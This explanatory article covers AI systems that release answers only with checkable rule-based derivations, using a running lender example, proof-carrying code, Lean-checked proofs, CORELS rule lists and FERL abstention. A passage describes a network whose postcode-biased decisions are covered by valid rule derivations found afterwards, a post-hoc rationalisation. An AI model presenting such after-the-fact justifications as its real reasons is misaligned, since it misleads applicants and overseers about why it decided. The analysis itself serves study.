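# AI models that must justify each answer from explicit rules: benefits, costs and after-the-fact justification

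## Refusing to answer without a rule-based justification

Some AI systems give an answer only when they can derive it from explicit rules, in steps that a person or a program can check. Otherwise they withhold the answer, even if it is probably right. This approach combines automated reasoning, where programs have checked proofs for decades, with statistical work on classifiers that may decline to classify a difficult case. It attracts most interest for decisions that somebody may later have to defend, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a refusal of parole.

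### The parts of the design

A *predictor*, which may be a neural network or just the rules themselves, proposes an answer. The *rule base* holds the explicit if-then rules that count as grounds for an answer. A *derivation* is the sequence of steps that applies those rules to stated facts to reach the answer. A *checker*, which can be a program or a person, accepts or refuses the steps without relying on whatever produced them. If the checker accepts, the system gives the answer together with its derivation. Otherwise it withholds the answer, which machine-learning papers call rejection or abstention.

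Mathematics has the strictest checkers. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every step is legal and the proof uses no unproven assumptions. In *SCOPE* (Li, 2026), a small language model (135 million parameters) picks operations from a list of 194, a symbolic engine does the arithmetic, a compiler turns the result into proof text, and Lean checks the proof. If the model picks badly, the system may fail to answer, but Lean will not accept an invalid proof.

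Outside mathematics, facts and rules usually start out in ordinary language, and a person or program has to translate them into formal terms. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring scenarios by formal argument, uses a language model for this. A user describes a new fact or rule in plain English, and the model proposes a formal version. The user sees that exact version before it takes effect, and a symbolic engine that contains no language model computes what follows. Templates generate the explanation text, so a user can still explore and edit a scenario by hand if the language model fails.

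### A lender with three rules

Consider a lender whose rule base contains three rules.

- R1: if income is at least 40,000 and there has been no default in five years, approve.
- R2: if there has been a default in the last two years, decline.
- R3: if debt payments exceed 45% of income, decline.

Three people apply, none of whom has ever defaulted.

| Applicant | Income | Debt payments | Rules that match | Result |
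|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52,000 | 20% of income | R1 | Approve |
| B | 34,000 | 20% of income | none | Prediction withheld |
| C | 60,000 | 50% of income | R1 and R3 | Open |

The derivation for A is short. The income is 52,000, which is at least 40,000, and there has been no default in five years, so the answer under R1 is "approve". A checker has to compare these two conditions with the application and confirm that R1's conclusion is "approve".

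B's income is too low for R1, and neither ground for declining applies. Suppose the lender also runs a neural network trained on past loans, which estimates a 93% probability that B will repay. The system still withholds this prediction because no rule leads to it. The system gives no answer rather than declining the loan, so B's file goes to a loan officer or some other procedure.

Alglave and Cousot (2026) make this distinction exact in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. They start from a set of facts, add every conclusion whose premises are already in the set, and repeat until nothing new appears. A claim is justified if it ends up in the set and refuted if its negation does, so, in their words, "absence of justification is not negation". This gives four possible outcomes: justified only, refuted only, both, or neither. If "decline" counts as the negation of "approve", then approval is justified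 but not refuted for A, neither for B, and both for C. For someone with low debts who defaulted last year, it is refuted but not justified.

Ordinary rule-based classifiers tend to give an answer even when, as in B's case, no specific rule applies. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses a definition in which a rule set ends with a default rule, which has no conditions and supplies the answer when no other rule matches. A lender whose default was "decline" would turn B down, and the only recorded reason would be that no other rule applied. A system that requires a positive justification cannot use a default rule. C's case is an example of what the paper calls *negative overlap*, in which two rules with different conclusions match the same case. The paper's definition leaves such cases to a tie-breaking strategy. The lender's three rules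 do not include one, so they do not yet determine C's answer.

The lender can check for cases like B and C before such applicants apply. Siala and colleagues show that two rules overlap exactly when some possible input satisfies the conditions of both, and that a rule set has a gap exactly when some possible input satisfies no rule's conditions. A standard logic solver can check for both. This rule base is easy to check by hand. R1 and R2 can never clash, because an applicant with no default in five years has none in the last two, but R1 and R3 can. A well-paid applicant with low debts who defaulted three years ago matches no rule, which is a gap that B does not reveal.

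### Coverage and selective accuracy

Two numbers describe how a system with the option to withhold performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs for which it gives an answer. *Selective accuracy* is the share of correct answers among those it gives. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, write the decision as a function g(x), equal to 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is then the expected value of g, and the *selective risk* is

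E[loss × g] / E[g],

the average loss over the answered cases alone. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, selective accuracy is 1 minus the selective risk. A lender that receives 1,000 applications, answers 700 and gets 630 of those right has a coverage of 70% and a selective accuracy of 90%.

Neither selective accuracy nor coverage means much alone. A system that answers only one easy application in a thousand can have perfect selective accuracy and still be useless. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) points out that the only way to raise a fixed classifier's selective accuracy is to reject more of the cases it would have got wrong, which lowers coverage. In *L2loRe*, Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti report that their system raised accuracy from 73.5% to 80.3% on 200 test cases from the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of loan records, by withholding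 34% of its predictions.

A system can answer fewer cases without becoming more accurate on those it does answer. Withholding answers raises accuracy only when the predictor is wrong more often on the withheld cases than on the rest, and the cases that lack a rule may not be the ones it gets wrong. Suppose the lender's network is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, and the rules let through 700 of its answers, of which 616 are right. Coverage falls to 70%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, because the rules screened out many people like B whom the network had judged correctly. These figures are invented, but nothing in the design prevents such a result.

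### Three grounds for withholding an answer

The oldest reason for refusing to answer is that the model is uncertain. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that a recogniser that may decline to classify does best by answering only if the probability of the most likely class reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold depends on the penalty for refusing. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as E + wR, where E is the share of cases the system gets wrong, R is the share it rejects, and w is the penalty for a rejection relative to an error. If the best guess has probability p, answering adds an expected 1 − p to the total and withholding adds w, so the system should withhold when p is below 1 − w. With w = 0.1 the threshold is 90%, so B, at 93%, gets an approval.

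More data does not always remove this kind of uncertainty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes two cases where it does not. The recorded features may not determine the outcome, or the chosen type of model may be unable to express the true relation between features and outcome.

A system may also withhold an answer because the input is unlike anything in its training data, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. Broken sensors, deliberate manipulation and slow changes in the population can produce such inputs. If every past borrower in the lender's records drew a monthly salary, a seasonal fisherman would be a novel input, and there would be little reason to trust the network's probability for him. R1 would still approve him if he earned 52,000 and had never defaulted.

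The third ground for refusing is that no acceptable justification exists. It is independent of the other two: B is an ordinary applicant with a confident prediction and no rule, while the fisherman is an unusual applicant whom a rule happens to fit. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to withhold predictions that come with poor explanations. The paper argues that confidence is the wrong test here, because a model that has learned a shortcut can be accurate and confident while relying on the wrong features. Its explanations are importance scores for each input feature, a looser standard than a derivation.

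Lenders and colleagues had already built a classifier that withholds confident predictions, on grounds of fairness. It looks for rules that link a demographic group to unfavourable outcomes, compares the person with similar people inside and outside a favoured group, and withholds a confident prediction that fails both tests. (When the prediction is both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it, which is a much bolder step than withholding.)

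In some systems these grounds overlap. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a system that learns rules that match a case by degree, from 0 to 1. The degree of match becomes evidence for the rule's conclusions, and the rest counts as ignorance. The system keeps the best-supported answer and any other whose evidence trails it by no more than the ignorance, and abstains if it has to keep them all. Suppose a single rule bears on a case and favours approval nine to one. If it matches to degree 0.9, approval gets 0.81, declining gets 0.09 and ignorance is 0.10, so only approval survives. If it matches to degree 0.2, the figures are 0.18, 0.02 and 0.80, so both answers survive and the system abstains. This system measures uncertainty by how far its rules fall short of matching the case. The lender's rules, by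 contrast, match fully or not at all, and B's 93% comes from a network that doesn't use them.

Refusing to give unexplained answers is also different from explaining a refusal. Fernandes and Rocha's classifier abstains when a case's score lies between two thresholds. Their method then explains the refusal by finding the smallest set of features whose values keep the score there, whatever the values of the other features. Punzi and colleagues withhold a prediction when a small change to the input would reverse it, and report the nearby case that would have received a different prediction. In both systems, only uncertainty determines who gets an answer. The lender's system could turn B away without an explanation, although one would be easy to give, since it is a list of the conditions that failed, starting with an income 6,000 below what R1 requires.

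### Why people propose the requirement

One reason to require a justification is that people should be able to contest decisions about themselves. European law already gives them some rights to an explanation. In case C-203/22, which concerned an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The description must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to the passage quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz notizen. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. Both concern explanations of decisions already made, so a rule that no decision may be issued without a justification would go further.

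Requiring explicit rules also makes mistakes easier to find. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the inputs, more than half of all files will contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well, and a defendant could check it at a glance.

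Some people who worry about advanced AI also favour a legal duty to explain because they expect it to burden systems that work in inhuman concepts the most, and so to steer developers towards systems people can follow. This depends on regulators being able to tell whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer or only sounds convincing.

### Explanation by design and explanation added afterwards

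*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining classifiers, distinguishes models that are explainable by design, where the explanation is part of how the model computes its answer, from models that nobody can read directly. The second kind gets a *post-hoc* explanation from a separate procedure applied to the finished model.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If they matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, and if they match it 90% of the time, a tenth of them are false. An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers but misdescribe how the model reached them. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may have used only those.

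Explainability by design now extends beyond small rule lists to language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model whose output passes through a layer of concepts with human-readable names. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. Part of each output still goes through a channel without named concepts, and a list of contributing concepts is not a derivation of the output. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research lacks foundations, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners and found that 9 used only interpretable models. It reasons that these nine did not need to verify that an explanation reflects the model, because the model's construction guarantees it.

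That guarantee holds only if the system uses the rules to compute its answer, and the lender's design does not specify whether it does. In one version, the program tests A's application against R1 and approves it because R1 matches. In another, the neural network proposes approval, and a second program then searches the rule base for a derivation of "approve" and finds R1. A receives the same letter in both cases, and the checker accepts the same derivation. In the second version, R1 explains why the lender released the answer, which it would have withheld without a rule, but not why the network proposed approval. If the letter presents R1 as the network's reason, it is a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a justification composed to fit an answer already reached.

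## What checking a derivation proves and what it leaves open

The checker accepts A's derivation in both versions of the lender's system because it examines only the steps, not where they came from. Designers want this property because it lets people use answers from a source they have no reason to trust. It also limits what people can learn from an accepted derivation.

### Small checkers and untrusted producers

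Finding a justification can be much harder than checking one. Suppose a program outputs 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Dividing both numbers by 21 confirms that it is a common divisor. Any common divisor must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 21, so none can be larger than 21. Anyone can confirm the answer without knowing how the program found it or whether the program has bugs. Computer scientists call an algorithm *certifying* if it returns a witness, such as this equation, with every answer.

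*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a similar scheme for a computer that runs a program from an untrusted source. The computer's owner, the *consumer*, publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. A fixed procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The program's author, the *producer*, proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The consumer recomputes the formula, checks the proof against it, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

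The producer has the harder job. To reason about a loop, for example, the producer has to find a statement that stays true on every pass, which in general is very hard. Checking that each pass preserves the statement is then mechanical. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already applied the method to programs that run inside the core of an operating system. Some of these were packet filters, which pick out the network traffic an application needs. According to Necula, the filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones under a standard interpreter, which checks memory accesses while the filter runs.

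The consumer still has to trust the safety policy and the proof checker, but both can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code. It also cites a finding that early Java browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines, and at that rate even this checker would contain about one. Still, a person can read 2,700 lines closely, which nobody can do with a neural network. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false statement through.

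Checking can also take a lot of time and computing power. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) let a language model outline a proof and outside solvers fill in steps, provided that each solver returns a certificate. They warn that certificates can be large and that checking them can take up most of the running time. It is still unknown whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly (the P versus NP question), though most researchers expect that the answer is no.

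Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, extends the approach to systems built around language models. In one example, a clinical tool breaks its recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support from the documents it retrieved. Yet one claim, that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range, contradicts the drug's official label, which is among those documents. Koomullil therefore also counts the evidence against each claim and has Lean certify that the total evidence against the claims stays below a limit. If it does not, the system can drop the claims responsible and release the largest part of the answer that it can certify, instead of withholding the whole answer.

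Koomullil tries to verify only that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs, not that a diagnosis is correct. A language model supplies some of those inputs by judging whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim. The certificate lists the correctness of these judgements as a named assumption. In a test on questions that require several documents, the system caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction.

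A second test went less well. An AI agent proposed actions on a file system, and Lean checked each proposal against declared safety conditions. The check stopped 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns, but the target was 95%. Lean applied the declared conditions correctly, but they did not cover the other third of the unsafe actions.

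### Five links between an application and a letter

The derivation is the third of five links in the chain that a justified answer depends on. A's derivation applies R1 to two facts, the income and the clean record. A checker that accepts it establishes that A should get an approval if the two facts are true and R1 is a rule the lender should follow. The checker cannot test whether those conditions hold.

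| Link | In A's case | A failure that the checker would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input to facts | A clerk reads the payslip and enters 52,000 | The payslip shows 25,000, and the clerk has swapped two digits |
| Choice of rules | The rule base supplies R1 | Rents have doubled since the lender wrote R1, and many people on A's income now default |
| Derivation | The program applies R1 to the facts | None, if the checker works |
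| Conclusion | The system treats "approve" as the answer to A's request | The authors of R1 had loans of up to 10,000 in mind, and A has asked for 30,000 |
| Sentence the user reads | A letter tells A the result | The letter promises a fixed interest rate, which no rule mentions |

These failures need different remedies. Comparing a sample of files with the original payslips would reveal swapped digits, but not that R1 has gone out of date. To detect that, the lender needs records of which borrowers repaid. Someone has to write down what "approve" covers, and templates like those in ABDA-NL can keep extra promises out of the letter. If a language model turns A's documents into facts, the first link can also fail because a formula has a different meaning from the original sentence.

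The checker is still useful when another link fails, because it narrows the search. If A's loan turns out to be a mistake and the derivation was valid, an investigator can skip the arithmetic and examine the two facts and the one rule that the derivation used. A bare probability from a network may come with no such list of assumptions to check.

### Valid, true and causal

People who call an explanation "correct" may mean that the derivation is valid, that its premises are true, or that it caused the answer. A derivation is valid if each step follows from earlier steps, the stated facts and the rules. It caused the answer if the system reached the answer by carrying out those steps. A derivation can have any one of these properties without the others.

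The first case is a derivation that is valid and has true premises but did not cause the answer. Suppose the network in the lender's second version has learned to favour A's postcode. It proposes approval, and the search program then finds R1. A does earn 52,000, and R1 permits the loan. A's neighbour across the road, in the next postcode, has the same income, the same debts and an equally clean record, but the network proposes "decline" for the neighbour. Neither R2 nor R3 matches, so the system finds no derivation and withholds the answer. A gets a loan at once and the neighbour waits for a loan officer, although R1 fits them equally well. Checking the derivations would not reveal the postcode's influence, because every derivation the lender has issued is valid and none mentions a postcode.

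With the swapped digits, the program in the first version really does approve A because it has 52,000 on file. Its derivation is valid and causal, and it is an accurate account of what the program did, but A earns 25,000. An engineer could inspect the software for weeks without finding anything wrong. (A false premise does not always spoil the conclusion. If A earned 45,000, R1 would still apply.)

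A derivation can also be causal and start from true premises, yet be invalid. Suppose the lender's program stores incomes as text and compares them alphabetically. An applicant who earns 9000 then passes the test of "at least 40000", because 9 comes after 4. If the program reports its steps accurately, the derivation shows how it reached the approval, including the wrong comparison. A separate checker that compares the amounts as numbers will reject the derivation. An invalid step is the only kind of defect in these examples that a checker is certain to catch.

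Proof-carrying code does not need the causal property. Necula notes that if someone tampers with a program and its proof, and the proof still passes the check, the altered program is also safe. The consumer wants to know whether the program is safe, and any valid proof shows that it is. A's neighbour, however, wants to know why A got a quicker answer, and swapping one valid derivation for another could hide the reason. Establishing the cause requires other evidence, such as experiments that test whether changing a stated reason changes the answer.

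### What the medical expert systems left out

Even a derivation with all three properties can leave an important question unanswered. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, used if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor could see why it requested a piece of information and which rules had led to its advice. Those rules did produce the advice, so MYCIN's explanations were causal, unlike those of the lender's second version.

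Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in April 1975 titled "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule keeps MYCIN from recommending tetracycline for young children, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently discolour developing teeth. Without that reason, a doctor can't tell how much harm breaking the rule would do, or weigh stained teeth against an infection that no other drug will cure.

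Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a MYCIN rule that pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug from another family, the aminoglycosides, but leaves out the fact that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. They explain that the rules were "largely designed for efficiency" and often omit mechanisms that experts know but a novice may need in order to understand a decision.

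Other programs shared MYCIN's problem. Swartout (1981) observed in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* that programs usually explained themselves by converting their code, or a record of its execution, into English. This can describe well what a program did, but it can't explain why that was reasonable unless a programmer has written the explanation in advance. Swartout was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) describes a solution, which was to generate the advice program automatically from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and to record how each part came about. If the program lowered the dose for a patient with high blood calcium, the XPLAIN system could trace that step back to the fact that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more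 likely.

XPLAIN's justifications end in medical facts that the program takes as given, so it only moves the unproven premises back one step. This is still an improvement, because a cardiologist can look for evidence about calcium and heart rhythms more easily than about an unexplained line of code. In the 1970s the researchers thought of such justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey was calling them "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers understand why somebody wrote a rule, and improve it, but do not prove it right.

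R1 has the same gap as the tetracycline rule. B can find the threshold of 40,000 in the rule base, but not the lender's reason for choosing 40,000 rather than 30,000, which is probably what B would most like to know.

Mathematicians can also check a proof without understanding why it works. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten manuscript, until every step seemed to check. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. This lack of intuition didn't make the theorem any less true, which is why mathematics can get so much out of checking alone.

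### AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP

The method's most impressive results so far are in mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, and OpenAI released another later that day. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that Leslie Valiant had posed the question in 1979 and that many experts saw it as a step towards P versus NP. Both proofs come with versions for Lean.

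The theorem concerns square tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger tables, each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product of the chosen entries. The determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds them all. A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that lets computers find determinants quickly. The two proofs show that permanents have no comparable shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications.

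According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that a table with n rows needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant. With logarithms to base 2, a polynomial bound n^k equals 2^(k log n). For any k, c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker but leads to the same conclusion.

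The Lean version of Claude's claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP runs to about 73,000 lines in 324 files (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Anthropic released it before any mathematician had checked the argument by hand. In the past, the result would have remained uncertain for months or years while referees read it. But Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the Lean versions a much stronger guarantee of correctness than journals normally ask for. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier came with 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), more than any person could check by reading.

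People still have to read the statement of the theorem, which corresponds to the "conclusion" link in A's case. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that was not the one intended. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Reading a statement can also be a large job. The essential definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, take up about 5,600 lines.

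### What lending and medicine lack

Mathematics suits this method partly because mathematicians adopt axioms and definitions as premises, so those premises need no evidence. Koomullil lists three axioms as the standard ones that a Lean proof may rely on, and a single command shows which assumptions a given proof uses. But A's income and a patient's kidney function are facts about the world, and the payslip or laboratory result used to establish them can be wrong.

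It also helps that mathematicians agreed on what VP ≠ VNP means decades before anyone could prove it. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for A to deserve a loan or for a patient to need a drug. The lender can define "approve" as whatever its rules imply, but then a valid derivation shows only that the lender has followed its own rules, not whether those rules are good.

A mathematical proof also stays valid when premises are added. But rules for loans and treatments have exceptions, so a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. R1 supports a loan for C until somebody looks at C's debts, and then R3 supports declining it. To rule out such reversals, a checker would have to confirm both that the steps supporting the answer are sound and that no other rule or fact counts against it. Even then, it could only check the answer against facts that somebody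 had entered.

Finally, a proof of VP ≠ VNP establishes the theorem no matter how the model found it, even if the model guessed the theorem first and found the proof afterwards, as mathematicians often do. But someone who has been refused a loan may care a great deal whether the model made the decision first and found the justification afterwards.

Software lies somewhere in between. Necula's guarantee concerns an idealised model of a particular processor, so it holds on a real machine only if the chip behaves like the model. This is usually a safe assumption because manufacturers design chips to fit a written specification. No such specification exists for borrowers or patients. The lender could make its derivations more trustworthy by taking incomes from tax records instead of payslips and defining in writing which loans R1 covers. But to defend the 40,000 threshold, it would need to know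 how many people on either side of it repay their loans.

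## Models that compute their answers from explicit rules

The lender could defend its threshold by having a program learn the rules from repayment records. The system then computes every answer from those rules, as in the first version of the lender's system, which approves A because R1 matches. A derivation in such a system records the computation, so it shows how the system reached its answer unless the steps are recorded wrongly. People can also write the rules themselves, and some recent systems combine hand-written rules with a language model that only puts each question into a form the rules can use.

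### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

The lender's three rules form a *rule set*, which has no order, so they do not settle C's case. A *rule list* puts the rules in order and uses the first one that matches. The lender declines C if R3 comes first, but approves C without looking at C's debts if R1 does. The order is part of the reason for the answer, so a letter that quotes only the matching rule omits part of the reason.

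*ABDA-NL*, the scenario tool, shows such conflicts instead. It would label C's approval "undecided" and B's "absent". A user can then rank R3 above R1, which means C is declined.

A *decision tree* tests one condition at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the answer. Every applicant reaches exactly one leaf, and the path to that leaf works as a rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) notes that every rule list is a decision tree and that every tree has an equivalent rule list. A tree and its equivalent list can differ in size. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites a 1987 result by Rivest that lists of a given size can express more than trees of that size.

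A path through a tree accurately records the tests the program performed, but it can still mislead. Suppose the lender's tree first tests whether income is at least 40,000 and then, on both branches, declines anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income. C's path reads "income at least 40,000, debt payments above 45%, decline". The program performed both tests, but the income test made no difference. Izza (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proves that for some functions the superfluous part of a path can be arbitrarily large, and finds superfluous conditions across a wide range of published trees. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) examines trees in which up to 60% of the features on some paths are redundant. A program can remove these conditions. The shorter explanation would be more useful to C, who could stop worrying about the income threshold,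 but it would no longer record every test the program performed.

### Optimal rule lists

Angelino and colleagues' program, CORELS, learned this list from the Florida court records that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
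- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

R = ℓ + λK,

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by more than one percentage point. This price also limits the length of the list. With two possible answers, a list that always gives the commoner one is wrong at most half the time, so an optimal list can't have more than 50 rules.

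Finding the best list of rules is difficult because 100 possible rules can form about 94 million different lists of four. CORELS avoids examining most of them because later rules apply only to cases that earlier rules haven't caught, and so can't correct earlier mistakes. The errors of the first few rules plus the penalty for using those rules are therefore a minimum for the total of every longer list that starts the same way. If this minimum is no better than the total of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards all of those longer lists at once. When no candidates remain, the best list found is provably optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS typically finds this list in seconds and takes about ten minutes to prove that no other is better.

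The proof holds only for the training data, the candidate rules and the chosen λ. Another λ could produce a different optimal list, which would change the predictions for some people.

### What the default rule does

The last rule in the list is a default whose condition "simply asserts true". It gives whichever outcome was more common among the training cases that no earlier rule matched.

The other three rules all predict rearrest, so every favourable prediction in this model comes from the default. It covers people over 23 with at most three prior offences, women aged 18 to 20 with at most three, and people aged 21 to 23 with none or one. These groups have little in common, but they all get the same prediction because it was the majority outcome across the groups combined. Even if most of the young women were rearrested, the list would still predict no rearrest for them unless adding a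 separate rule for them lowered the total error by more than λ.

Like the other rules, the default has statistical support, which comes from the leftover cases as a whole. But it also applies to inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, including typing errors. Designers still use defaults in medicine. In *Classification Based on Association Rules Algorithm for Breast Cancer* (2026), a patient whose tumour matches no rule would get whichever label, "malignant" or "benign", has more training cases left after the program has pruned its rules.

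Without its last line, the default, the list gives no answer when none of its rules apply. Suppose that out of 1,000 past cases the three rules apply to 400 and get 130 wrong, while the default covers the other 600 and gets 200 wrong. The full list then has an error of 33% and, with λ = 0.01, a score R of 0.36. Removing the default lowers coverage from 100% to 40% but raises accuracy only from 67% to 67.5%, because the default was almost as accurate as the rules. The shortened list would also only predict rearrest or give no answer, and a judge might easily take a missing answer as a favorable sign.

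A court that wanted justified predictions in both directions would need rules that predict no rearrest, for example for people over 40 with no prior offences. CORELS selected its three rules for a list with a default prediction for everyone else, so its proof of optimality does not apply to a list that withholds answers. Such a list would need a new objective that penalises each withheld answer. Some designers answer every case by passing those the rules don't cover to a black-box model.

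### Rules that match by degree

A fixed threshold of 40,000 treats incomes of 39,900 and 40,100 as entirely different. Fast Evidential Rule Learning (FERL), a system by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, avoids this by letting rules match by degree. Its larger versions draw many random samples from the training data and find the best cut in each. The median cut becomes the threshold, and the more the cuts vary between samples, the more gradually the rule takes effect.

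Suppose the lender's records give a threshold of 40,000 and a transition zone from 35,000 to 45,000. One rule covers high incomes, where 90% of past applicants deserved approval, and the other covers low incomes, where 20% did. At an income of 41,000, the high-income rule matches to degree 0.6 and the low-income rule to degree 0.4.

Let φᵢ be the degree to which rule i matches and pᵢ(c) the share of class c among that rule's training cases. Each rule gives weight φᵢpᵢ(c) to class c and leaves 1 − φᵢ as ignorance. FERL combines the rules by multiplying:

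u = ∏(1 − φᵢ)

s(c) = ∏(1 − φᵢ + φᵢpᵢ(c)) − u

Here u is the ignorance that remains after all the rules have been applied, and s(c) is the support for class c. These numbers add up to less than 1 because the formula leaves out combinations in which one rule supports approval and the other supports declining, so FERL divides each number by their total. It then drops any class whose support is below the highest support by more than the ignorance.

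At 41,000, u is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Support for approval is (0.4 + 0.54) × (0.6 + 0.08) − 0.24, or about 0.399, and support for declining is about 0.183. The table gives the values after division, with a second applicant for comparison.

| | Income 41,000 | Income 44,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the high-income rule | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Match with the low-income rule | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Support for approving | 0.485 | 0.801 |
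| Support for declining | 0.223 | 0.103 |
| Ignorance | 0.292 | 0.096 |
| Support needed to stay in | 0.194 | 0.704 |
| Result | Both stay in, so FERL abstains | Approve |

The model gives no answer for the applicant earning 41,000 because the evidence for the threshold is too imprecise to separate 41,000 from 39,000. This is a better reason than a probability alone, and a loan officer can see which condition caused the doubt.

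FERL's ignorance also rises when a value lies far outside the range in its training data. In tests with such values, the combined strength of the rules fell from nearly 100% to 7%. This would not help with the seasonal fisherman if his income and debts were within the usual ranges. FERL has a separate score for unfamiliar cases within those ranges. With a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar cases, the score detected 36.5% of cases from a class missing from the training data.

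Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared FERL with other methods on 30 datasets. The largest version of FERL averaged 83.2% accuracy, 2.6 points more than the next best rule learner, FIGS, which adds up the outputs of several small trees. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features, averaged 81.1%, and FERL was not significantly better. Random forests, which combine many trees and are hard to read, averaged 86.6%. Rules that test one feature at a time do badly when the outcome depends on a weighted sum of many features, because they have to approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps. On the German Credit records, FERL got 73.3% and logistic regression 76.0%.

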